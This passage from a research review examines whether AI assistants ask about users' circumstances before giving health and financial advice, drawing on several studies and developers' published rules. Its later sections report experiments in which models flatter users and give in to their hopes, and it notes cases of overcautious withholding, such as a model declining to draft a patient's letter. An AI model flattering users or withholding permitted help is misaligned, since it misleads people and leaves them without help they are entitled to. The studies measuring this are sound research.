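When a user writes, RAISE looks up stored questions with a similar meaning and uses their sequences to guide what it asks. After each of the user's replies, the model checks whether it has enough information to answer safely and with confidence. If so, it answers.

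On Wu and colleagues' project page, the average score is 2.86 when the model asks no questions. It rises to 3.56 when the model decides for itself when it needs more information, and to 3.77 when the planned sequences are added, a total improvement of 31.6%. RAISE, which includes the planning, asks 2.7 questions on average, compared with 2.5 without it. Roughly three quarters of the gain therefore comes from letting the model decide when to ask. The search that plans the sequences adds the rest, though it made almost no difference for one of the models, Deepseek-7B.

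The total gain of 0.91 points is about three quarters of the gain from full profiles. This comparison is rough because the averages don't cover exactly the same models and cases, but it fits the idea that a few facts can produce most of the improvement.

The rule for when to stop asking questions is cruder than a value-of-information calculation. It considers whether the answer would be safe, but not whether another fact would change the answer enough to justify asking for it. Asking was no trouble in this test because the replies came from stored profiles rather than real users, who can get bored, forget a debt or close the chat.

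Wu and colleagues may have got more from three facts than Kempermann and colleagues got from five because RAISE fits its questions to the request, while Kempermann and colleagues used the same ranking of facts for every question on a theme. The two studies also score answers differently. PENGUIN rewards empathy, but the judge in Kempermann and colleagues' study considers only the likelihood and severity of harm and the safeguards in the answer, so it wouldn't necessarily rate a more empathetic answer as safer.

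### Financial advice from ordinary questions

The best evidence for answering at once comes from a study of financial advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write a message to an AI model describing their finances and asking how to spend and invest. Many of the messages gave little detail. Vereckey's article on the research for MIT Sloan, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, gives a typical example, in which someone asks where to invest $50 to begin with and $25 a month after that.

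The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. For each year of a simulated person's life from age 22, they chose a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment and replaced its details with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 gave its advice, which the researchers turned into amounts to spend, save and invest. Chance events such as job losses and market returns then determined the person's situation the following year.

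The advice was good by the standards of economic theory, and better than what most respondents were doing. Over 99% of the simulated people would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and would gradually reduce the proportion of their money in shares from about age 45. Almost everyone over 30 would have a decent reserve of savings. Many respondents had very little saved, so advice to save more and buy a broad fund would help them even if the assistant knew almost nothing else about them.

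GPT-5.2 made mistakes when people's circumstances had changed. It told people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending too sharply, even when they had savings to live on. It also relied on rules of thumb and let people spend too little in retirement.

A more detailed message improved the advice in a study by Choukhmane and colleagues. Their "academic" version of the message gave the person's full financial position, and the resulting advice kept spending steadier and used fewer rules of thumb. The extra detail did not make the model better at rebalancing investments after the market moved.

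This result doesn't prove that full information produces better financial advice, because the academic version added more than facts about the person. It also set out assumptions about the economy, asked for the kind of advice a regulated professional would give, and mentioned life-cycle planning and modern portfolio theory. The researchers judged the advice by how closely it followed life-cycle theory, so mentioning the theory could have improved the result even without the extra facts. A version that added only those facts would have been a better test.

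The wording of ordinary messages also affected people's wealth. Messages from men, from people with more financial knowledge and from people who had used AI for financial advice before led to about 5% more wealth at retirement. According to Vereckey, women and people with less financial knowledge had roughly $50,000 less at age 60, and people new to AI advice had almost $100,000 less.

The researchers tested why men and women got different advice by adding a label such as "I am a man" at random to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. The label alone accounted for about a third of the gap in how much the model recommended putting into shares, and the rest came from what men and women had written. Choukhmane told Vereckey that the model might be making reasonable inferences from gender, which it should ideally state, or might have picked up a bias in training. An assistant that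 asks how much the user could bear to lose has much less reason to guess this from their gender.

### What gets lost between the user and the assistant

In an Oxford-led trial, people left out important symptoms even though they had a full description of the case. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios written by doctors. One described a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible causes of the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

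| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people without a chatbot did better at naming a condition and about equally well at choosing the level of care.

The fall from 95% to under 35% happened in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation in only 66% to 73% of cases, which accounts for about 26 points. At least another 34 points were lost when people left the right suggestion out of their final answer. Better questions from the models would mainly recover the first 26 points. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and only about a third were right, so fuller information might also have made the choice easier by ruling some out.

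Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked, but the other nine never did. Thirty conversations are too few for a reliable rate, but more than half of these users left necessary information out of their first message even though they had just read the case.

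The trial has other limits. Participants described someone else's illness and might have been more thorough about their own pain. The models date from 2024, and later ones would do better when given the whole scenario, but that wouldn't necessarily help users who leave out the same symptoms. Full information is also not always enough, because these models recommended the wrong level of care in almost half of cases even when they had it, as the table shows.

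In real conversations, people leave out facts they don't realise are relevant. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected about 11,000 health conversations from public records of chatbot use. In one type, a user asks how to lower a laboratory value and mentions only later that a doctor has said the cause is genetic and nothing can be done. The researchers give examples but don't estimate how common this is. They found that 55% of the conversations ended after a single exchange, so an assistant's first reply is often its only chance to ask.

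Users also ask leading questions about treatments they already have in mind. Paruchuri and colleagues found these in about 23% of messages about treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them and agreed that 18 concerned an inappropriate treatment. Someone who asks only for the right dose of a herb has already decided that the herb suits their condition, and may see no reason to describe the condition.

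One result from Kempermann and colleagues seems to contradict this. For each theme, they asked 100 regular users of AI models to rank the 14 facts by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals to rank the same facts by how much they mattered for safe advice. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, compared with about 1.8 expected by chance. The order in which the researchers added the facts also made no significant difference to the safety scores.

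Both findings can be true. The users in the ranking exercise saw a list, which reminded them of facts they might not have thought of while typing. They were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. The list contained standard facts such as income and debt, so the exercise could not show whether people would mention that they take a blood thinner, or that a stranger online recommended the investment. The ranking does suggest that users can recognise many of the relevant facts when they see them. If so, naming two or three in the reply may be enough to prompt users to provide them.

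### Whether people answer the questions

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google tested the Wayfinding AI, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash they trained to ask for such facts. In the main experiment, 130 Americans each discussed a health question of their own with both this version and the ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding AI asked specific clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary version.

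People rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful, better adapted to their situation and better at understanding their goals. Conversations about the cause of a symptom were longer (5.0 turns compared with 3.3), and users gave far more information in response to questions. But when asked to compare the two AIs directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would choose in future.

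The layout may explain some of these results. The Wayfinding AI showed its best answer so far in a separate column and kept the main column for questions, while the ordinary version had one column. Sayres and colleagues added the separate column after testing an earlier version that put questions in the middle or at the end of long answers. Only one of ten participants directly answered any of those questions. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

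People will still reply to questions that follow an answer. In the first round of interviews, where the answers were shorter, one prototype answered immediately and then asked questions, and nine of the ten participants directly answered at least one. Another prototype asked questions for at least four turns before answering. All ten participants answered its questions, and eight preferred it. However, they had agreed to a one-hour session with a researcher, so they were presumably more patient than someone asking about a sore throat at home. An assistant that gives a provisional answer and then asks a question should at least keep the answer short and put the question where people will see it.

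Neither study shows that an assistant's questions lead people to better decisions. Sayres and colleagues measured what people thought of the conversations but did not check whether the advice was correct. Bean and colleagues checked whether people reached the right decision but did not compare assistants that ask questions with assistants that don't. An experiment could combine the two by giving Bean's participants an assistant like Google's and counting how many called the ambulance.

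### Facts that the assistant has but doesn't use

In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, users had usually already disclosed the fact that made the advice dangerous. They had mentioned an ulcer, an operation or suicidal thoughts in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to what it knew but did not add a warning or suggest seeing a doctor.

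Part of this may be unfair to ChatGPT. The researchers built each profile from all the user's earlier conversations, some from as far back as 2022, and ChatGPT would not always have had access to those when it replied. Lack of access does not excuse the cases where the fact was in the same conversation, and asking another question would not have helped in those cases.

Stored facts can also make a model less sensitive to missing information. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) tested this with ten invented people and 30 requests for advice, on subjects from marathon training to job offers. Five models answered under four conditions: with no information about the user, with stored facts, with a list of unknowns, and with both. The list covered the person's body, time, history, roles, feelings and the consequences they face, and marked each as unknown unless the model had a fact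 about it. GPT-5.2 scored the answers using notes on which facts mattered in each scenario.

Litvak and Liu's figures show that stored facts did more good than harm overall. Answers became more useful, and all five models gave less harmful advice. However, with stored facts alone, between 3.7% and 11.7% of answers contained made-up information, compared with 1% or less without them, and the models pointed out fewer relevant gaps in their knowledge. Litvak and Liu emphasise this danger.

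| Share of answers with harmful advice | No information | Stored facts | List of unknowns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 13.0% | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 17.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 11.7% | 10.3% | 9.0% |

In every model, the list of unknowns reduced harmful advice more than the stored facts did, even though the list contained no information about the user. It also roughly doubled the number of relevant gaps the models mentioned. But a model can avoid harmful advice by giving less advice, and when models had only the list, their answers scored 0.5 to 0.7 points lower for usefulness, out of 5, than when they had only the facts. When given both, the models kept most of the usefulness and made up less.

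In one scenario, a 67-year-old man who has had prostate cancer asks for help with a letter telling his doctor that he will refuse all recommended vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 had his medical history in both versions. When it had only the stored facts, it mentioned the cancer but still wrote the letter. When it also had the list, it held off on writing the letter and asked whether he had talked to his oncologist.

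That reply is safer, but it withholds a letter from an adult who had said he was comfortable with the risks. A conditional answer could have explained why vaccines may matter more after cancer, urged him to check with his oncologist, and included the draft. Litvak and Liu's scoring would probably have penalised that answer for including the draft, since their safety measure marks down a model that supports a user's plan before raising the critical missing facts.

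## Do current assistants ask, and what do their developers tell them to do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions for their assistants, and both companies mostly prefer that the assistant answer rather than ask a question. In tests, assistants rarely ask, although newer models seem to do better on health topics.

### OpenAI's current rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Because models now take more consequential actions, OpenAI wants them to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The rules are now based on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to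 human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms, which resembles a very general suitability duty.

A new subsection called "Consider context carefully" gives more specific guidance. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user first if the recipient's bank details have changed.

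Stating an assumption is often a good substitute for a question. "I'm assuming you won't need this money for five years" takes a few seconds to read, and a saver who is buying a house in March can object. A stated assumption can also warn people about dangers they haven't heard of, as in "I'm assuming you don't take blood thinners". But a model can only state assumptions it has identified, so this doesn't help if it never considered when the saver would need the money.

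*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and reports that when a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can, which amounts to a conditional answer. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and it should check with users who might later regret their request, such as someone about to send an angry email. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise something the user has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as their decision.

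Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The bill-paying example is one of these, because changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud and hardly anyone would want the agent to pay without checking. The example gives much less guidance on the saver with £20,000, for whom an immediate answer would probably be right but occasionally disastrous.

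The new subsection also covers facts the model already has. KIberblick reports that the model shouldn't use stored information just because it's available, since the information may be outdated or mean something else. The model should distinguish what users said from what it inferred about them, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. For financial advice, this would mean treating "I could live with a 30% loss" differently from a guess about risk tolerance based on the user's job. Users can ask how stored information affected an answer, and the model should explain this fully and accurately.

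OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way.

### How the rule on asking developed

OpenAI's first Model Spec, in 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). By February 2025, the heading had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*).

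In a long explanation of the rule in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to weigh how much harm a wrong assumption would do against the inconvenience of a question. This is the idea of value of information in ordinary words. The model should first look for the missing fact in the conversation, in files or on the web. Unless a mistake would be too harmful or the request was too unclear, it should then "take a stab" at the task and tell the user what further information would help. It could also ask a question and start work at the same time.

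The examples show where OpenAI drew the line:

- A user who wants a Valentine's card for her husband should get questions about tone and shared memories, because a generic card is no use to her.
- A user who asks about colleges in Rochester should get an answer about Rochester, New York, with an invitation to say if they meant another one.
- A user who asks for the roster of the Giants should hear "which Giants?", because three well-known teams have that name. If the model remembers that the user supports the San Francisco team, it can go ahead.
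- A user who sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle should get a request for the medicine's name, not a guess that it is ibuprofen.

Only the Valentine's card example depends on facts about the user's life, and a bad card would do little harm. The others concern what the user's words mean or what a picture shows. A model that learned from these examples would probably get better at noticing that three teams share a name than at noticing that a saver hasn't mentioned retirement.

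The rule was also a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the Model Spec, so the model could set it aside because of context alone, such as the user's history. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models outrank users, so a company that finds questions annoying can tell the model not to ask any. In one example, a developer wants only the translated code in the reply, so the model should choose the runtime environment itself instead of asking.

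### Medical, legal and financial requests

OpenAI's October 2025 version had a stronger rule for advice that normally comes from licensed professionals. OpenAI told the model to provide information but not definitive advice, and to add a short disclaimer. A developer could turn this rule off, for example in a product for a clinic, but a user could not.

In one example, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. In the acceptable reply, the model says it can't give direct financial advice, adds that broad index funds suit most people better than individual shares, and suggests a professional. It then offers to research Acme or discuss why the user is interested in it. In the unacceptable reply, the model declines and says the decision depends on the user's goals, timeline and risk tolerance. The acceptable reply is more useful, but the model doesn't ask for those facts in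 either reply, even though they are the right ones to consider.

Another user gets dizzy when standing up quickly. The unacceptable reply simply diagnoses orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure on standing. The acceptable reply explains that this is the usual cause, mentions dehydration and certain medicines, recommends standing up slowly, and says when to see a doctor. A doctor would also ask which medicines the user takes.

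In both cases, OpenAI dealt with the missing facts by making the advice less definite. This works reasonably well in the dizziness case, since nearly everyone can safely stand up more slowly, but less well when someone must choose between two options that are each bad for some people. Less definite advice also fits developers' legal incentive to keep answers generic.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an 18 August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could help when a user assumes a herb is suitable and asks only for the right dose. Mowshowitz considers the October 2026 version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, despite the reorganisation.

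Separate usage policies bind the people and companies who use the models. In October 2025 OpenAI's policies barred tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic has required businesses that give consumers such advice through Claude to have a qualified person review it and to disclose the use of AI. Neither policy prevents an assistant from asking questions, but a cautious business might keep its assistant from asking them because advice based on the answers would be tailored.

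### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's constitution, its main statement of how Claude should think and behave, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's latest revision has, if anything, widened the contrast between the two companies' approaches. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic wants Claude's advice to be frank, tailored to the person's situation, and based on care rather than defensive caution. Claude can't tailor advice to a situation it knows nothing about, so this implies that it should sometimes ask.

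Anthropic favours answering over asking in its system prompts, the standing instructions it adds to conversations in the Claude app. In late 2025 it told Claude to do its best to address a query, even an ambiguous one, before asking for clarification, and to avoid overwhelming people with more than one question per reply. When someone wanted financial or legal advice, it told Claude to provide the facts the person needed to decide rather than confident recommendations.

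One question per reply is a sensible limit in a chat, but it makes the choice of question important. In the RAISE experiments, the assistant asked 2.7 questions on average, which would take about three replies under this limit. Many users won't stay that long, so Claude's first question should be the one most likely to reveal that a recommendation would be disastrous for the user.

These prompts don't apply when a developer or researcher uses Claude through Anthropic's API. A test run that way measures how the model behaves without these prompts, which may differ from what people see in the app.

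Google has been less explicit. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's models against published rules, using 23 that DeepMind had written for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. Those rules barred Sparrow from giving any medical or financial advice, which left no reason to ask about a user's circumstances.

Ahmed and colleagues turned each company's rules into test messages, 20 per rule, and had language models judge the replies. When each company's model judged that company's replies against its rules, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on the rule about regulated advice.

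That lower score may not mean GPT-4.1 gave people worse help. On a rule about preventing imminent harm, the judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI had asked for generic advice and a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording. A model that gave useful, specific medical advice could have lost marks in the same way. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced OpenAI's own tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.

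### A proposal for important decisions

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published draft text in 2026 that a developer could add to such documents (*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*). Under this draft, an assistant would often ask clarifying questions before giving advice, but would give a recommendation if the user wanted one and the assistant had enough context. OpenAI's October 2025 rule had the opposite default, which was to attempt an answer unless there was a reason not to.

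The draft also has the assistant question how the user is making the decision. If the stakes are unusually high, the assistant might ask whether the user should be deciding quickly, alone, or with the information they have. It might point out a third option to someone who sees only two. These questions change what the user does next more than they collect facts about the user, and a calculation that treats the user's options as fixed would give them no value. For example, the assistant could ask the saver with £20,000, "Do you have to decide this month?"

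Such questions can easily become irritating. Forethought suggests that the assistant ask only if it thinks the user would thank it for the new perspective, now or in hindsight. The assistant has more reason to ask when the decision is more consequential and the user's view of it is narrower.

A more contentious part of the draft lets the assistant raise ethical considerations the user hasn't mentioned, if it does so openly. In one scenario, an executive at OpenAI asks for advice on running a meeting and dividing computing power between teams. The assistant recommends a meaningful increase for the team that works on AI alignment, and says this is partly because of the wider benefit to society. This is close to the Emanuels' deliberative model, in which a doctor argues for certain values. Some people would reasonably see the recommendation as the assistant pursuing its own agenda, since the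 executive hadn't mentioned the benefit to society.

In Forethought's ideal replies, the assistant asks less than the draft might suggest. It says that it needs an answer before it says more in only one of the draft's four scenarios, the one about computing power. When the executive replies that there is no time for a longer process, the assistant accepts this and makes a recommendation. In another scenario, a product manager at the bank Monzo feels an "itch" to do something else. The assistant first describes several options, from founding a company to part-time consulting, and then asks what is behind the itch, suggesting possible reasons such as boredom, money and a lack of meaning.

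Forethought also gave the four scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in April 2026. The assistants did worst with the chief executive of an AI company who was unsure whether to pause development after ambiguous safety warnings. They mostly wrote detailed strategic analyses, and rarely questioned how the chief executive was making the decision or mentioned likely biases. In the scenario about an executive's computing problem, they gave strong opinions on the details instead of asking about constraints. They did acceptably on the career question, though Forethought wanted more interest in the reasons for the user's restlessness. When a Senate aide was choosing which bills to prioritise, a couple of assistants mentioned the benefits of a pandemic bill, but only in passing.

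These tests are informal. One researcher did all the work in a couple of days, writing the ideal replies and judging the assistants by how closely their answers matched. Someone who values quick answers might have preferred the detailed analyses. Three of the four scenarios involve people with unusual power, and only the career question resembles what most users ask.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

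Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested more systematically whether models ask. They used 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels which questions have more than one possible answer. Of these, 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of the story. They tested ten models, including six from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. The other four were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

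When Su and Cardie asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but GPT-4 identified only 15% to 27%. When the models had to answer the questions instead, typically more than 95% of replies contained an answer. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in no more than about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards immediate answers.

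The paper's title may overstate the models' ability to recognise ambiguity. Most of them tended to label too many questions ambiguous, so they were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones without being able to tell the two kinds apart. Su and Cardie also told the models to answer the questions directly, an instruction that discourages asking and that ordinary chatbot users don't give.

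Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They also asked clarifying questions even less often, although a passage about one film of *Annie* doesn't show which film the user meant.

The models also noticed different kinds of ambiguity than people did. People often pointed to missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle. The models mentioned scope much less and too often said that several people or things shared a name. Models may therefore be better at seeing ambiguity in a particular word than at noticing that the user has left something out, which is the skill that personal advice requires. This evidence is weak, though, because none of the questions depended on the user's circumstances.

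### Better results in health and finance

OpenAI's comparison is more encouraging. GPT-5.5 Instant missed needed context less often than older models or physicians did. OpenAI reports that, across 3,500 responses, the reviewing physicians also rated the model higher on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions, and help with health decisions. This ranking alone doesn't show that the model asks enough, because it could rank first and still often fail to ask. OpenAI also has an interest in the result.

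The improvement is plausible because OpenAI has worked on this skill directly. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies for the company and pointed out, among other things, where a model may have missed important context. OpenAI uses their comments to create criteria for evaluating later models.

In finance, assistants can ask about users' preferences fairly well when that is part of their assigned task. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people talk to advisers based on language models in a laboratory study. The advisers had to find out what each person wanted from an investment and then give guidance. They often matched human advisers at finding out preferences, but could struggle when a person's needs conflicted, such as wanting both high growth and no risk of loss.

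When the adviser misunderstood what a person wanted at this stage, its guidance had little effect or even steered them towards unsuitable investments. Participants preferred advisers with an extroverted manner and trusted them more, even though those advisers gave worse advice. A developer that relied on satisfaction ratings could therefore choose the worse adviser.

### Why the results differ

These experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

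| Source | Models | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | Ten older models | Ambiguous factual questions | Clarifying questions in about 5% of replies at most |
| Sayres and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People's own health questions | Specific clarifying questions in 8% of first replies |
| Forethought | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in April 2026 | Four important decisions | Mostly detailed analysis, with too few questions |
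| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Instant | Representative health conversations | Missed needed context less often than older models and physicians |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Models set up as financial advisers | Finding out investment preferences | Often as good as human advisers |

How often an assistant asks is hard to interpret without knowing when it should have asked. Suppose that 10 conversations in 100 need a question. An assistant could have an asking rate of 8% because it asked in eight of those 10, which would be very good, or because it asked in eight of the other 90 and missed every conversation that needed a question. The 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be close to either case. OpenAI's physicians judged whether the model had missed context that it needed, which is harder to measure but much more informative.

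Su and Cardie counted a reply that contained both an answer and a question as asking, so the low rates don't come from excluding models that answer before asking. But they counted a reply with no question as a plain answer, even if it listed all three actresses who played Annie. A model that followed OpenAI's 2026 instruction to cover every possibility could therefore appear to ignore ambiguity. For a factual question, such a list is usually better than asking which film the user meant. A closing line such as "let me know if you meant a different Rochester" is also hard to classify because it invites a correction without asking a question.

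The age of the models explains part of the difference. Su and Cardie's May 2026 paper tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's comparison suggests that asking has improved since then, at least in health. In April 2026, Forethought still found that assistants asked too little, but on subjects where developers may have put in less effort than on medicine. None of these tests covers a model released since September 2026.

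In several of the experiments, models asked less when they had more to read. Wikipedia passages had this effect in Su and Cardie's test. Forethought believed the attached document in the computing scenario distracted the assistants from the larger question. In Litvak and Liu's experiment, models with stored facts about a user pointed out fewer of the relevant gaps. If the same happens with connected bank accounts, an assistant that can see the saver's £20,000 may be less likely to ask what the money is for.

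## Does learning about users make assistants agree with them more?

An assistant that asks a saver what the $20,000 is for may also learn what the saver hopes to hear. The answer "It's for a house, but my brother doubled his money in shares last year" states a goal, but it also strongly suggests that the saver would like to be told to buy shares, and the assistant may recommend them for that reason. In several experiments, models agreed more with users they had information about, although the increase ranged from almost nothing to 45 percentage points, and in one experiment the information made advice more critical. The researchers supplied the information in all of these experiments, so none tested an assistant that learned it by asking.

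### Facts, goals and hopes

Suppose a user has £18,000 in savings, spends £2,000 a month and made 30% on his shares last year. He feels he has a gift for trading and wants to leave his job to do it full time. One assistant replies, "You clearly have a talent for this, and with savings behind you, now is the time to back yourself." Another replies, "A 30% return on £18,000 is £5,400, and you spend £24,000 a year. Even if you repeat last year's success, you'll run out of money within twelve months. I'd keep the job and trade with a small amount."

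Both replies are tailored to the user, but the first fits its verdict to his self-image and mentions his savings only to support that verdict. The second bases its advice on his finances, so the advice should change if he turns out to have £600,000.

Goals are harder to classify because they are wishes that should affect the advice. If he would gladly live on £1,000 a month to get out of the office, a lower income is a better outcome for him than for most people. But hoping that trading will make money doesn't make it more likely to. A rough test is whether the assistant would give the same advice to someone with the same circumstances and goals who was hoping to hear "don't do it".

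### What models do with information about a user

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students at American colleges, with about 90 messages from each student. They gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all ten. A reply counted as "agreement sycophancy" if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

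The models answered with no context, with a student's real conversations, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model had written from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
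| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A profile had a much larger effect on three of the models than the conversations it summarises, even though it can't contain more about the student. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. Knowing the user doesn't explain all of the increases, because some models also became more agreeable after reading long conversations that had nothing to do with any user, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout's case.

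Jain and colleagues also measured "perspective sycophancy", in which a model mirrors the user's point of view without necessarily praising them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had a very accurate picture of a student's politics, the student rated the match a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale. Knowledge of the user does seem to cause this kind of sycophancy.

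In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented person. Because agreement is sometimes correct, they counted it as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, though by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had little effect, and a long conversation about maths and science slightly reduced agreement.

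This is better evidence than the student experiment that a model responds to who the user is, because it separates the effect of a fitting profile from that of an irrelevant one. However, the researchers designed the messages to elicit agreement, so the 7 points show how sensitive the models are, and the effect in everyday use may be very different.

Learning how a user feels can also make a model agree with them more. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, had seven models judge the behaviour in Reddit posts, first as a stranger's and then as the user's own. The models dropped between 28% and 46% of their critical verdicts when the behaviour was presented as the user's. A note that the user had been feeling lonely raised that share by another 13 points on average, a note about distress by 10, and a note about joy by 8.

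Wu and colleagues found that facts about a user's emotions and mental health improved the scores of personal advice more than any other facts did. But when an assistant seeks out these facts, they may also lead it to leave out the criticism the user most needs.

### When a profile makes advice more critical

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that models giving personal advice agreed with users less when they knew about them. Nine models answered 250 questions with and without a short description of an invented user, including details such as age, employment, education and personality. Another model then compared each pair of replies. The personalised reply accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 27% of pairs, compared with about half if the description had made no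 difference. The personalised replies were more sympathetic and more hedged, but they challenged the user more.

In dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, the descriptions made replies more sympathetic but didn't change whom the replies blamed. In debates, the descriptions made models more open to the user's side in about 70% of comparisons.

Kelley and Riedl think the model's role explains the difference, since an adviser uses personal details to diagnose a problem, while a debating partner uses them to get along. They may be right, but they also drew the descriptions at random, so the details revealed little about which answer the user wanted to a particular question. They also didn't instruct the models to personalise. Both differences could explain why Jain and colleagues got a less encouraging result. A more critical reply isn't always better, since a model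 that knows a tenant is anxious might wrongly blame her anxiety for a problem her landlord is causing.

In another test, one model advised a simulated user whose immediate preference conflicted with a long-term goal. The user argued back for ten rounds, and the adviser gradually gave in to the preference. A description of the user made no significant difference, but the adviser gave in significantly more often when the user argued from invented personal experience. An assistant may therefore be more likely to give in to a trader who says "I've always learned best by jumping in" than to one who only states his age and income.

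### How the user's wording changes the reply

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute varied only the wording of users' messages. They took 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and rewrote each one as a set of statements. Three models responded, and two models scored the responses for sycophancy. Responses to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose with the user's expressed confidence, so "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement.

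Some of this gap is almost inevitable, since a person who only asks a question hasn't offered an opinion to agree with. The attempted remedies are more informative. Having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Sycophancy fell most when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the model that answered never saw the original statement.

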